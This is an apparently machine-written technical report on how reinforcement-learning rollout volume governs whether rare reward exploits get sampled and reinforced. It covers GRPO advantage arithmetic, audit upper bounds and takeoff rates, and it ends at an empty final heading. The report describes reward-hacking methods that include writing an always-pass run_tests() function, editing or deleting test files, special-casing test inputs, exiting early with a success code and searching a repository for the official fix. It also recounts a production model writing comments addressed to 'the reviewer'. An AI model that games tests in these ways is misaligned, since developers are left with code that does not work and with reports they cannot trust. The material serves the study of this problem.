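# Rollout volume and the discovery of rare reward exploits

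## How reinforcement learning samples and rewards behaviour

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply these methods after pretraining, often to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs in some attempt, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring. A short training run may end before any attempt exploits a flaw, while a longer run on the same tasks finds the exploit and reinforces it.

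Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a case of this on purpose, out of 992 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt asks for a solution and mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate it, but never shows that function. Nothing stops the model from writing a run_tests() of its own. If it does, the scoring program runs the model's version as well, and a version that approves everything earns full reward for code that solves nothing. (The reward is half a point for code that compiles, plus three points for passing either the real tests or the model's.)

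Suppose, for illustration, that a model does this in one attempt out of 100,000. Someone who read a few hundred of its answers would almost certainly find only ordinary code, some of it wrong. A training run of five million attempts would contain about fifty of these fakes, even if the model never became more likely to write them, and each would get the top score.

### One update

A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task, from the prompt or starting state to the final score. For a mathematics question, it consists of reasoning and an answer, and for a coding agent it may include dozens of commands and their outputs.

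The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over actions in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's situation as the text so far and its action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole rollout. The probability of a behaviour such as overwriting the tests is the sum of the probabilities of all the rollouts that would count as doing so. The model doesn't store this sum, so the practical way to estimate it is to sample many rollouts and count how many show the behaviour. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per problem before training began.

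Training then repeats a cycle, which *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. The training system picks a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates several rollouts for each. A checker, a learned reward model or a human judge scores the rollouts. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

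An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than its comparison set, and it determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that rollout. The comparison is needed because a raw score carries little information. For example, a perfect score is worth learning from if the model nearly always fails the problem, but it gives no reason to change anything if the model always solves it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), bases the comparison on a critic, a second network that estimates how well the model should do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes GRPO as a dominant approach for training on automatically checkable tasks.

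In each update, the policy produces a group of rollouts for each prompt, and GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. The number of rollouts in a group is the group size. Because the comparison uses only rollouts from the same group, GRPO usually needs far more samples per prompt than PPO does, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

In the run_tests() problem, a group of 16 rollouts might contain fifteen with code that compiles but fails (0.5 points each) and one with a fake test function (3.5 points). The group average is about 0.69. The fake scores 2.8 points above the average and each failure scores 0.19 below it, so the update pushes the policy toward the fake and slightly away from the failures. (GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.) An honest solution in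 place of the fake would have received the same advantage, because it would have earned the same score and the algorithm receives only scores.

If all sixteen rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, although it took as much compute to generate as any other. A group can therefore push the policy toward a rare action only if at least one of its rollouts takes that action and succeeds, which is the central point of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026).

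### The model produces its own training data

Zhao and colleagues divide training after pretraining by where the examples come from. Off-policy learning uses examples from sources other than the current model, such as human demonstrations, a stronger model's outputs, or rollouts from earlier versions of the model. In on-policy learning, the current model generates the examples. GRPO is on-policy, as is most of the training this report covers.

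The difference between fixed data and on-policy sampling matters for rare flaws. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of 100,000 worked solutions. If none of the solutions tampers with tests, repeated passes through the data won't introduce any tampering examples. If a few do, the developer can find and delete them before training starts. The developer can't screen the data in advance for an on-policy run, because the model generates it during training. Every update draws new samples, and each sample is another chance for behaviour that nobody has seen before to appear.

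The data also changes with the policy. When an update makes an exploit slightly more probable, the next batch contains slightly more of it for later updates to reinforce. Conversely, a behaviour that becomes less probable early in training appears in fewer rollouts afterwards, and it can disappear before it has had much chance to succeed. Off-policy learning, by contrast, can show a model behaviour that it would hardly ever generate itself. This makes demonstrations useful, but it also means that a contaminated dataset can teach an exploit directly.

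Most large runs are only approximately on-policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with GRPO and no demonstrations. The run generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them across sixteen updates of 512 outputs each. By the last update, the policy had already changed fifteen times since it generated the data. Engineers call this policy lag. It means that later updates use outputs from a slightly older policy, but it does not change how many attempts the run makes.

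### Rollout volume

The total number of attempts in a run is its rollout volume, written C here:

C = (prompts per update) × (rollouts per prompt) × (updates)

The product comes from *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to measure sampling compute. The paper counts rollouts rather than tokens because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate during training. The rollout is also a convenient unit for studying rare exploits, but a rough one, because an agent that issues eighty commands in one rollout has more opportunities to try something odd than a model that writes a single function.

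Published runs differ in volume by a factor of about ninety, and these are only a few of them:

| Run | Prompts per update | Rollouts per prompt | Updates | Rollout volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, default settings | 16 | 16 | about 230 on average | about 59,000 |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, groups of 16 | 32 | 16 | 200 | 102,400 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a search-tool model | 256 | 5 | 500 | 640,000 |
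| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32 | 16 | 10,400 | about 5.3 million |

Each rollout counts once towards C, however often the optimizer reuses it, so "updates" here means rounds of sampling rather than gradient steps. *Knowing When to Ask* reports 500 rounds of 1,280 rollouts each, which gives a volume of 640,000. The optimizer takes 80 small gradient steps within each round, and multiplying by all 40,000 steps would give 51 million, eighty times too high.

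Generating rollouts takes up much of the time in this kind of training. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of a training step when the update had to wait for all rollouts to finish. In their own tests, which used workloads with shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%. So a developer who spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning is largely paying for more rollouts or longer ones. Two runs with the same C can still behave quite differently, depending on how they divide their rollouts among prompts, groups and updates.

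### Reward exploits, and three things that can happen to them

A reward exploit is a behaviour that earns high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking is a model's use of such exploits, in training or afterwards. Both are possible because the reward stands in for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that objective, which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward that training optimizes. For example, passing a set of tests is a proxy for working code, and usually a decent one.

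Overwriting the test function is one of many coding exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists others: deleting or editing test files, writing special cases for the tests' inputs, and making the program exit early with a success code. The paper focuses on a subtler exploit. Developers often build coding tasks by copying a public software repository and reverting it to a point before a bug was fixed, and an agent can search what remains in the copy for the official fix.

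Definitions of reward hacking vary. Under one formal definition, which Wang and colleagues trace to Joar Skalse and co-authors, behaviour is reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. A model that fakes its tests only on problems it would have failed anyway doesn't meet this definition, because its true performance doesn't fall. The looser definition above includes this case and suits the present question better, because training reinforces the fake either way. Measured rates also depend on the definition used. Deng and colleagues label a rollout as a hack even when its solution is correct, if it also contains a test function that is rigged to pass bad code or is weaker than the real tests, so their figures include some tampering that gained the model nothing.

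Three different events are easy to confuse: an exploit exists, the policy samples it, and training makes it common. Evidence that one has happened is often weak evidence that the next has.

An exploit exists in the environment, meaning the task and its scoring, before training starts and whether or not any model finds it. Flaws of some sort are apparently widespread in industrial training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged over 10% of those in use. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share with a usable exploit was presumably smaller. Models may also make little use of an available exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems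 and 26 exploit types, built so that models would learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected, and they suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another.

An exploit is sampled if at least one rollout in the run contains it. The chance of this depends on how probable the exploit is under the policy and on how many rollouts the run draws.

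Reinforcement here means that training turns a rare exploit into something the model does often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it almost tautological that successful hacking during training strengthens the tendency to hack. This is true of a single rollout that beats its comparison set, but it does not necessarily hold for a whole run, because thousands of other rollouts also affect the same parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on text puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. When the timely switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the pretraining data, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the usual tool kept earning reward. The rare action in that experiment was the correct one,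 but GRPO has no way of treating a rare exploit differently.

Other rare behaviours do become common during training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs that gave stories about an ancient forest a hidden bonus if they contained a particular word. When that word was "Tuesday", the share of stories containing it rose from 0.16% before training to 47.7% after 100 updates. The setting is artificial and the model is small, and 0.16% is common compared with one in 100,000. But the result shows that training can make a behaviour common even if a casual reader of the model's output would probably have missed it at the start.

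Signs of reward hacking have also appeared in production training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after staff noticed, among other signs, that the model was writing code comments addressed to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. By then the behaviour had spread beyond the environments that first encouraged it. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the environments.

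If the environments stay the same, a larger C does not change which exploits exist. Bigger runs tend to need more environments, however, and Anthropic said that in spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. A larger C does affect sampling and reinforcement, possibly by different amounts. More rollouts give a rare exploit more chances to appear, but they also give honest solutions more chances to earn reward, and these may displace the exploit before it becomes common. The question is how much a given increase in C raises the chance that the policy samples an exploit at all, and how much it raises the chance that training then makes the exploit common.

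## The chance that a rare exploit is sampled

Suppose that a share p of rollouts contains a given exploit, and that p is the same for every rollout. One rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all N of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one contains it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − exp(−pN)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. Under this approximation, the chance of sampling the exploit depends only on pN, the expected number of rollouts that contain it. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many rollouts to reach the same chance.

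| Rollouts | Expected exploits, p = 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one, p = 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 63% |

If an exploit appears in each rollout with probability p, the chance of sampling it at least once in N rollouts grows almost in proportion to N while pN is well below one, then levels off. When pN equals one, a run contains one exploit on average, but it still has a 37% chance of containing none because other runs of the same size contain two or three. A 95% chance of sampling the exploit at least once requires about 3/p rollouts.

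Raising the chance of sampling a rare exploit from 5% to 95% takes roughly 58 times as many rollouts. That is less than the ninetyfold spread between the published runs in the table of rollout volumes above. If the same one-in-a-million exploit existed in both settings, a run of 59,000 rollouts would have about a 6% chance of sampling it, and a run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's size would have a chance above 99%.

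Researchers who study repeated sampling call the same quantity pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They mostly use it to measure capabilities, but Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful behaviour as well, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, use it to analyse reinforcement learning. For a reward exploit, "success" means that the rollout contains the exploit. (If a flawed checker decides what counts as a pass, even the ordinary pass@k of a coding benchmark includes some exploits.)

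### Rates that differ between prompts

An exploit may be easy to find in one task and nearly impossible to find in another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that safety failures were similarly uneven. In 81.7% of its combinations of prompt and model, three samples produced no failure, while a small subset of combinations accounted for most of the failures. Three samples would also miss many combinations with low failure rates, so the true concentration is probably less extreme.

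The spread of rates across prompts often makes little difference to the chance that a run samples an exploit at least once. If prompt i has rate p_i and receives n_i rollouts, the chance of never sampling the exploit is about exp(−Σ n_i p_i). When every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, this is the earlier formula with the average rate in place of p.

How exploit rates are spread across prompts matters when a run or an audit covers only some of the prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts have an average exploit rate of 1 in 100,000 rollouts. In one case, every prompt has that rate. In another, a single prompt has a rate of 1% and the rest have zero. With 100 rollouts per prompt, the chance of finding the exploit is about 63% in both cases. If the same 100,000 rollouts are instead divided equally among 100 randomly chosen prompts, the chance is still about 63% when the rates are equal, but it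 drops to 10% when only one prompt can produce the exploit, because the run has a 90% chance of leaving that prompt out.

The share of prompts on which the exploit has appeared at least once is more sensitive to how much the exploit's probability varies across prompts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the equivalent for correct answers, called coverage, by sampling up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Coverage was lower because the model's successes were concentrated in a small number of problems.

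Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of attempts. This seems odd at first, because the chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the number of problems with very low success rates. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with rates well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with rates under 1/k. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, an average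 that follows a power law implies this pattern of rates near zero.

If b = 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share. With one fixed rate p, increasing k from 1/p to 10/p cuts that share from 37% to about 0.005%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. On each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts, while the averages across problems or prompts mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception, with an average success rate that rose faster than any power law. Attackers had jailbroken it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise.

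If exploit rates are distributed similarly, which these data on solutions and jailbreaks can't establish, a run will first find an exploit on the prompts where it is easiest to find. It could then keep finding it on new prompts over several more orders of magnitude of sampling. The power law doesn't predict when the first exploit will appear, since that depends mostly on the prompts with the highest rates. Extending the curve from a few samples is also risky because, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, a term that dominates at small k can fade and leave a different slope at large k.

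### Rates that change during training

Kazdan and colleagues state that pass@k assumes each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed success rate. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after every update, so the exploit rate changes too. If a rollout at update t has probability p_t of containing the exploit, and each update uses n rollouts, the chance of sampling at least one exploit across all updates is about 1 − exp(−n Σ p_t).

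Until a run has sampled the exploit once, training can't have reinforced it directly. Any earlier change in its rate is a side effect of training on other behaviour. (What happens after the first rewarded exploit is a different process, with its own arithmetic.)

Reinforcement learning could, as a side effect, make rare behaviour more or less common, but there is some reason to expect it to become rarer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved in 64 attempts by about three. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes earlier studies with the same pattern, in which the trained model does better on the first attempt but the original model does better when both get many attempts. These studies counted correct solutions, not exploits, but a policy that concentrates on its usual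 approaches would presumably also try fewer unusual exploits.

In their puzzle experiments, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how often the model made the rare switch of tools and won on problems outside the training set. After 100 updates, this rate had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value in runs that used each training problem once, and had grown 2.5-fold in runs that used each problem eight times. The models had already sampled some successful switches by then, so part of the growth came from direct reinforcement.

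If an exploit becomes rarer early in a run, extending the run adds much less chance of sampling it than you would expect from the number of rollouts alone. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 100,000 rollouts and becomes ten times rarer after the first tenth of a 100,000-rollout run. The expected number of times it is sampled is 0.19, compared with 1 if its probability had stayed constant, and the chance of sampling it at least once is 17% instead of 63%.

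Once the policy and the prompt are fixed, the sampler draws each rollout separately, so the independence assumption is reasonable. But nobody knows the exploit rate p in advance, and every rollout from one policy has the same blind spots. If a developer thinks a model's exploit rate is equally likely to be 1 in 50,000 or zero, the average is again 1 in 100,000. But the chance of sampling the exploit in 100,000 rollouts is then 43%, compared with 63% for a known rate of 1 in 100,000, and more sampling can't raise it above 50%.

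### Zero and nearly zero

An exploit's rate is exactly zero if the environment makes the exploit impossible, for example because the model cannot write to the file that holds the tests. A language model's own probabilities are a weaker barrier, because its last step, the softmax, gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, at least in exact arithmetic. Brown and colleagues note that a model with this property would solve every problem given unlimited samples.

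Training runs draw a finite number of samples, so some exploits with a nonzero probability are in practice impossible to find. An exploit that needs ten surprising tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a rate of 10^−30, and no training run will sample it. A large enough run could sample an exploit with a rate of one in a million, but a few thousand samples would usually contain neither exploit and so could not distinguish the two cases.

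Sampling settings can determine whether a rare exploit is likely to be sampled. The temperature T replaces each token's probability q with q^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model chooses between an ordinary token with a probability of 99.9% and a token that begins an exploit, with a probability of 0.1%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the second token once in 1,000 times. At 0.6, which Brown and colleagues used for mathematics and programming problems, it picks that token about once in 100,000 times. At 1.2 it does so about once in 320 times, and at zero it never does. If the exploit requires several unlikely choices, the temperature's effects on their probabilities multiply.

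*Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared a temperature of 0.6 with a higher one. Training at the higher temperature produced less reward at first but more later, apparently because the model learned more from more varied rollouts. This gives developers a reason to train at higher temperatures, but the added variety also gives rare exploits more chances to appear.

Truncated sampling has a sharper effect. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the usual forms. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Everything else gets a probability of exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.95, the choice above always produces the ordinary token, and an exploit that has to begin with the other one becomes unreachable however many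 rollouts the run draws. (An exploit made entirely of retained tokens becomes slightly more likely, because the sampler shares out the probability of the discarded ones.)

Truncation leaves the exploit in the model. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its top-k sampling restricts the rollouts collected for training but leaves the model's own softmax untruncated. A later run without truncation could sample the exploit again. Some training runs already sample without truncation. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns off top-p truncation because its analysis requires that the sampler could have produced any token the updated policy might choose. An audit that uses a low temperature or truncation can therefore miss an exploit that appears in the model's training rollouts.

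### What a clean audit rules out

The formula can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the exploit rate when an auditor samples n rollouts and finds no exploit. The highest rate p at which this would still happen 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI audits and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% at the same 5% threshold takes 299 clean trials.

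At 95% confidence, a clean audit of 1,000 rollouts shows only that the exploit rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean about 300 exploits in a training run of 100,000 rollouts. In general, a clean audit of n rollouts limits the expected number of exploits in a run of C rollouts to about 3C/n. Lowering that limit to one requires an audit three times as large as the run. Even then, the chance of at least one exploit could be as high as 63%. Getting it below 5% would take a clean audit nearly sixty times the size of the run, which few developers would pay for.

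The limit is an upper bound on the true rate, which may be far lower or zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The unsafe completion is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand rollouts typically contained no unsafe completion, either before or after fine-tuning on the safe version. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to show that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer. Researchers have developed other ways to estimate rates too small to measure by counting failures, including those in *ALE* and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

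A clean result is also poor evidence that a fix has worked on a rare problem. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Finding no harm in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly favours either.

The 3/n rule fails if the audit covers too few prompts. Suppose the model always uses an exploit on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, so the average exploit rate is 1%. An auditor who samples 50 rollouts on each of 20 random prompts will miss the exploit 82% of the time, and would then report an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Sampling one rollout on each of 1,000 random prompts would almost certainly reveal it. Even an audit spread over many prompts, if done before training, limits only the starting exploit rate, which may change in the first few hundred updates.

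## How a rewarded exploit becomes common

Sampling an exploit once changes a policy very little. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 100,000 rollouts and each rewarded use adds 0.1 to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For a rare behaviour, that multiplies the probability by about 1.1. After the first success the rate is 1.1 in 100,000, and the next success takes about 90,000 more rollouts on average. The exploit needs about 115 successes to reach half of all rollouts, which takes a little over a million rollouts on average, about ten times as many as the first success. Half of those million rollouts are needed for the first seven successes. A run of 100,000 rollouts would probably sample this exploit and still end with a policy that hardly ever uses it.

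The figure of 0.1 is invented. The real increase depends on the advantage the algorithm assigns to a lone success, the learning rate, and how the rest of the batch changes the same parameters.

### The advantage of a lone success

Take a group of n rollouts in which one uses the exploit and scores 1, while the others fail and score 0. The average score is 1/n, so the exploit is 1 − 1/n above average and each failure is 1/n below. The standard deviation of the scores, which is the spread that GRPO normally divides by, is √(n − 1)/n. Dividing gives

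advantage of the success = √(n − 1)

advantage of each failure = −1/√(n − 1)

If one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these would be 0.94 and −0.06. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect rare-event amplification and use it deliberately to help a model learn more from problems it almost never solves.

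Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues derive the general case in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026). With k successes in a group of n rollouts, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(n − k)).

| Successes in a group of 16 | Each success, divided | Each failure, divided | Each success, undivided | Each failure, undivided |
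|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 9 | 0.88 | −1.13 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division also removes the effect of the reward's size. The fake test function earned 3.5 points, while ordinary failures earned 0.5, and it gets the same advantage, 3.87, as it would if the scores were 1 and 0.

An exploit gets a smaller advantage when honest solutions also score full marks. If eight rollouts solve the problem and a ninth fakes the tests, as in the row with nine successes, the exploit's advantage falls to 0.88, less than a quarter of what it would have been if only the exploit had succeeded. Each honest solution also gets 0.88, so their combined advantage is eight times the exploit's. If all the other rollouts succeed honestly, the exploit's advantage is zero.

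An exploit doesn't have to work every time to become more common. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO strengthens a feature when it is more common among a prompt's successes than among its failures, and weakens it when the reverse is true. By Bayes' rule, an exploit is therefore strengthened when it earns reward more often than the average rollout on the same prompt. An exploit that works 20% of the time would become more common on problems that the model solves 5% of the time, and less common on problems that it solves 50% of the time.

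### Three rules for the time to takeoff

In the simplest model of takeoff, the exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A softmax policy gives each of these two outcomes a number called a logit and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, z, which is the log-odds of the exploit. A small change in z changes the exploit's probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the time to takeoff depends on how fast each algorithm moves z. Let p0 be the starting exploit rate, η the learning rate and t the number of updates.

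The plain policy gradient climbs the expected reward, which in this model is p itself. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

dz/dt = ηp(1 − p), and dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)²

While p is small, the growth rate is close to ηp², and the time to reach one half is about 1/(ηp0). One factor of p appears because the policy has to sample the exploit before it can learn from it. The other comes from the softmax, in which the same change in log-odds adds less probability to a rare outcome than to a common one. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares this with supervised learning, where the examples arrive whether or not the model would have produced them. This removes the first factor of p and, with it, the slow start.

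If the algorithm divides advantages by the true spread of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), the equations become

dz/dt = η√(p(1 − p)), and dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The time to reach one half is now about 2/(η√p0). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for GRPO with a perfect checker and solves it exactly.

Under the third rule, each update moves the log-odds by a fixed amount η, so the exploit takes about ln(1/p0)/η updates to become common. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that an algorithm comes close to this if it divides by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation. Rad and colleagues get the same multiplicative growth from updates that penalize distance from the current policy.

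| Change in log-odds per update | p0 = 1 in 100 | p0 = 1 in 1,000 | p0 = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ηp(1 − p), plain gradient | 108 | 1,013 | 100,022 |
| η√(p(1 − p)), divided by the true spread | 20 | 63 | 632 |
| η, fixed step | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 |

Each entry is the number of updates until p reaches one half, in units of 1/η. Only entries in the same row are comparable, since a developer would choose a different learning rate for each algorithm. Making the exploit 100 times rarer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, multiplies that number by about 100 under the plain gradient, by 10 with division by the true spread, and by 1.7 with a fixed step.

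These rules count updates, but a single update can require many rollouts. Davis and Recht describe a form of rejection sampling that draws answers until it has a set number of successes, then trains on those. This method maximizes log p, so its steps are nearly constant in size while p is small. But each step needs about 1/p rollouts per success, so the total number of rollouts is again roughly proportional to 1/p0.

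### When most groups contain no success

GRPO estimates the standard deviation of the reward from the n rollouts in the group. At p = 1 in 100,000, dividing by the true standard deviation would give a success an advantage of about 316, but in a group of 16, no rollout's advantage can exceed 3.87.

When n × p0 is far below 1, a group contains one success with probability of about n × p0, and otherwise contains none and teaches nothing. A lone success pushes the log-odds by √(n − 1)/n, because the update averages over the group. The expected push per group is the product of the two:

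n × p0 × √(n − 1)/n = p0√(n − 1) ≈ p0√n

Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups has the same limit. For p0 = 1 in 100,000 and n = 16, the expected push is about 0.00004, while the rule based on the true spread predicts 0.003, about 80 times as much. The push is proportional to p0, as it was under the plain gradient, and the time to takeoff is about 1/(η√n × p0). In the units of the table, that is roughly 26,000 updates, whereas the 1/√p0 rule predicts 632. Dividing by the spread still speeds up the exploit's growth, but by a constant factor of about four for groups of 16. Once p passes roughly 1/n, most groups contain the exploit and the faster growth begins.

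This makes rare exploits much more sensitive to rollout volume than the formula for large groups implies. An exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many rollouts to be discovered, and about ten times as many to spread.

### Mroueh's recursion

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes GRPO's progress in a different way, as a sequence of complete optimizations. The analysis includes a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, here the model before reinforcement learning. Let β be the strength of the penalty, p_ref the reference policy's success probability and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, the next one succeeds with probability

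p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) × exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε))))

The formula is easier to read in log-odds:

log-odds(p_next) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε))

Each iteration starts again from the reference policy's log-odds and adds a bonus. The bonus is largest when success is very rare or nearly certain, and smallest when the probability of success is 0.5.

The derivation assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the algorithm uses the exact value of p and doesn't clip its updates, and that each iteration finds the best of all possible policies. Under these assumptions, Mroueh proves that every fixed point of the recursion lies above p_ref, provided p_ref is strictly between zero and one. If p_ref is zero, p stays zero. For an exploit, this result means that if its rate settles, it settles higher than it started, however strong the penalty.

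The sequence doesn't always settle. With β = 5, ε = 0.00001 and p_ref = 0.1%, the success probability goes from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15% and then up to 14%. When successes are rare, each earns a large bonus, but at 35% the bonus is too small to hold the policy that far from its reference. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the recursion takes an exploit from 1 in 100,000 to near certainty in one iteration. This is a poor guide to how long a real run would take, because the recursion treats p as known, while an estimate from a real group of 16 rollouts would almost always be zero.

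Mroueh also trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. On some problems the rate quickly reached 100%, on others it oscillated, and on those where it started at zero it barely moved. (Each rate came from 50 samples, so a measured zero could conceal a true rate of several per cent.)

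### A noisy start

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. When a group of 16 contains one success, all of that rollout's tokens receive 3.87: the exploit, but also the variable names, the comments and the length of the reasoning before it. The update has no second success to compare it with. Li and colleagues express the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio, whose square is

D² / (V1/k + V0/(n − k))

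D is the difference between the average gradients of successes and failures, and V1 and V0 are the variances of the success and failure gradients. If the two variances are equal, a group of 16 with eight successes has about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of a group of 16 with one success.

Pang and colleagues warn that rare events can dominate the updates and make their direction depend on which rollouts happened to be sampled. An exploit's first success may mostly strengthen incidental features of that one answer. But later successes share the exploit and not much else, so the updates that strengthen the exploit add up while the others partly cancel. How fast this happens depends on how similar the successes are. Ten fake test functions with nearly the same first line should reinforce one another more than ten unrelated tricks.

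Dividing advantages by the spread of rewards may not speed up takeoff, even though it amplifies the effect of a lone success. In puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs that used this division needed about one and a half times as many groups with a rewarded success to learn the rare switch as runs that didn't. This may be because division amplifies rare failures as much as rare successes, so prompts on which the usual behaviour nearly always works also produce larger updates.

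### How an exploit gets lost

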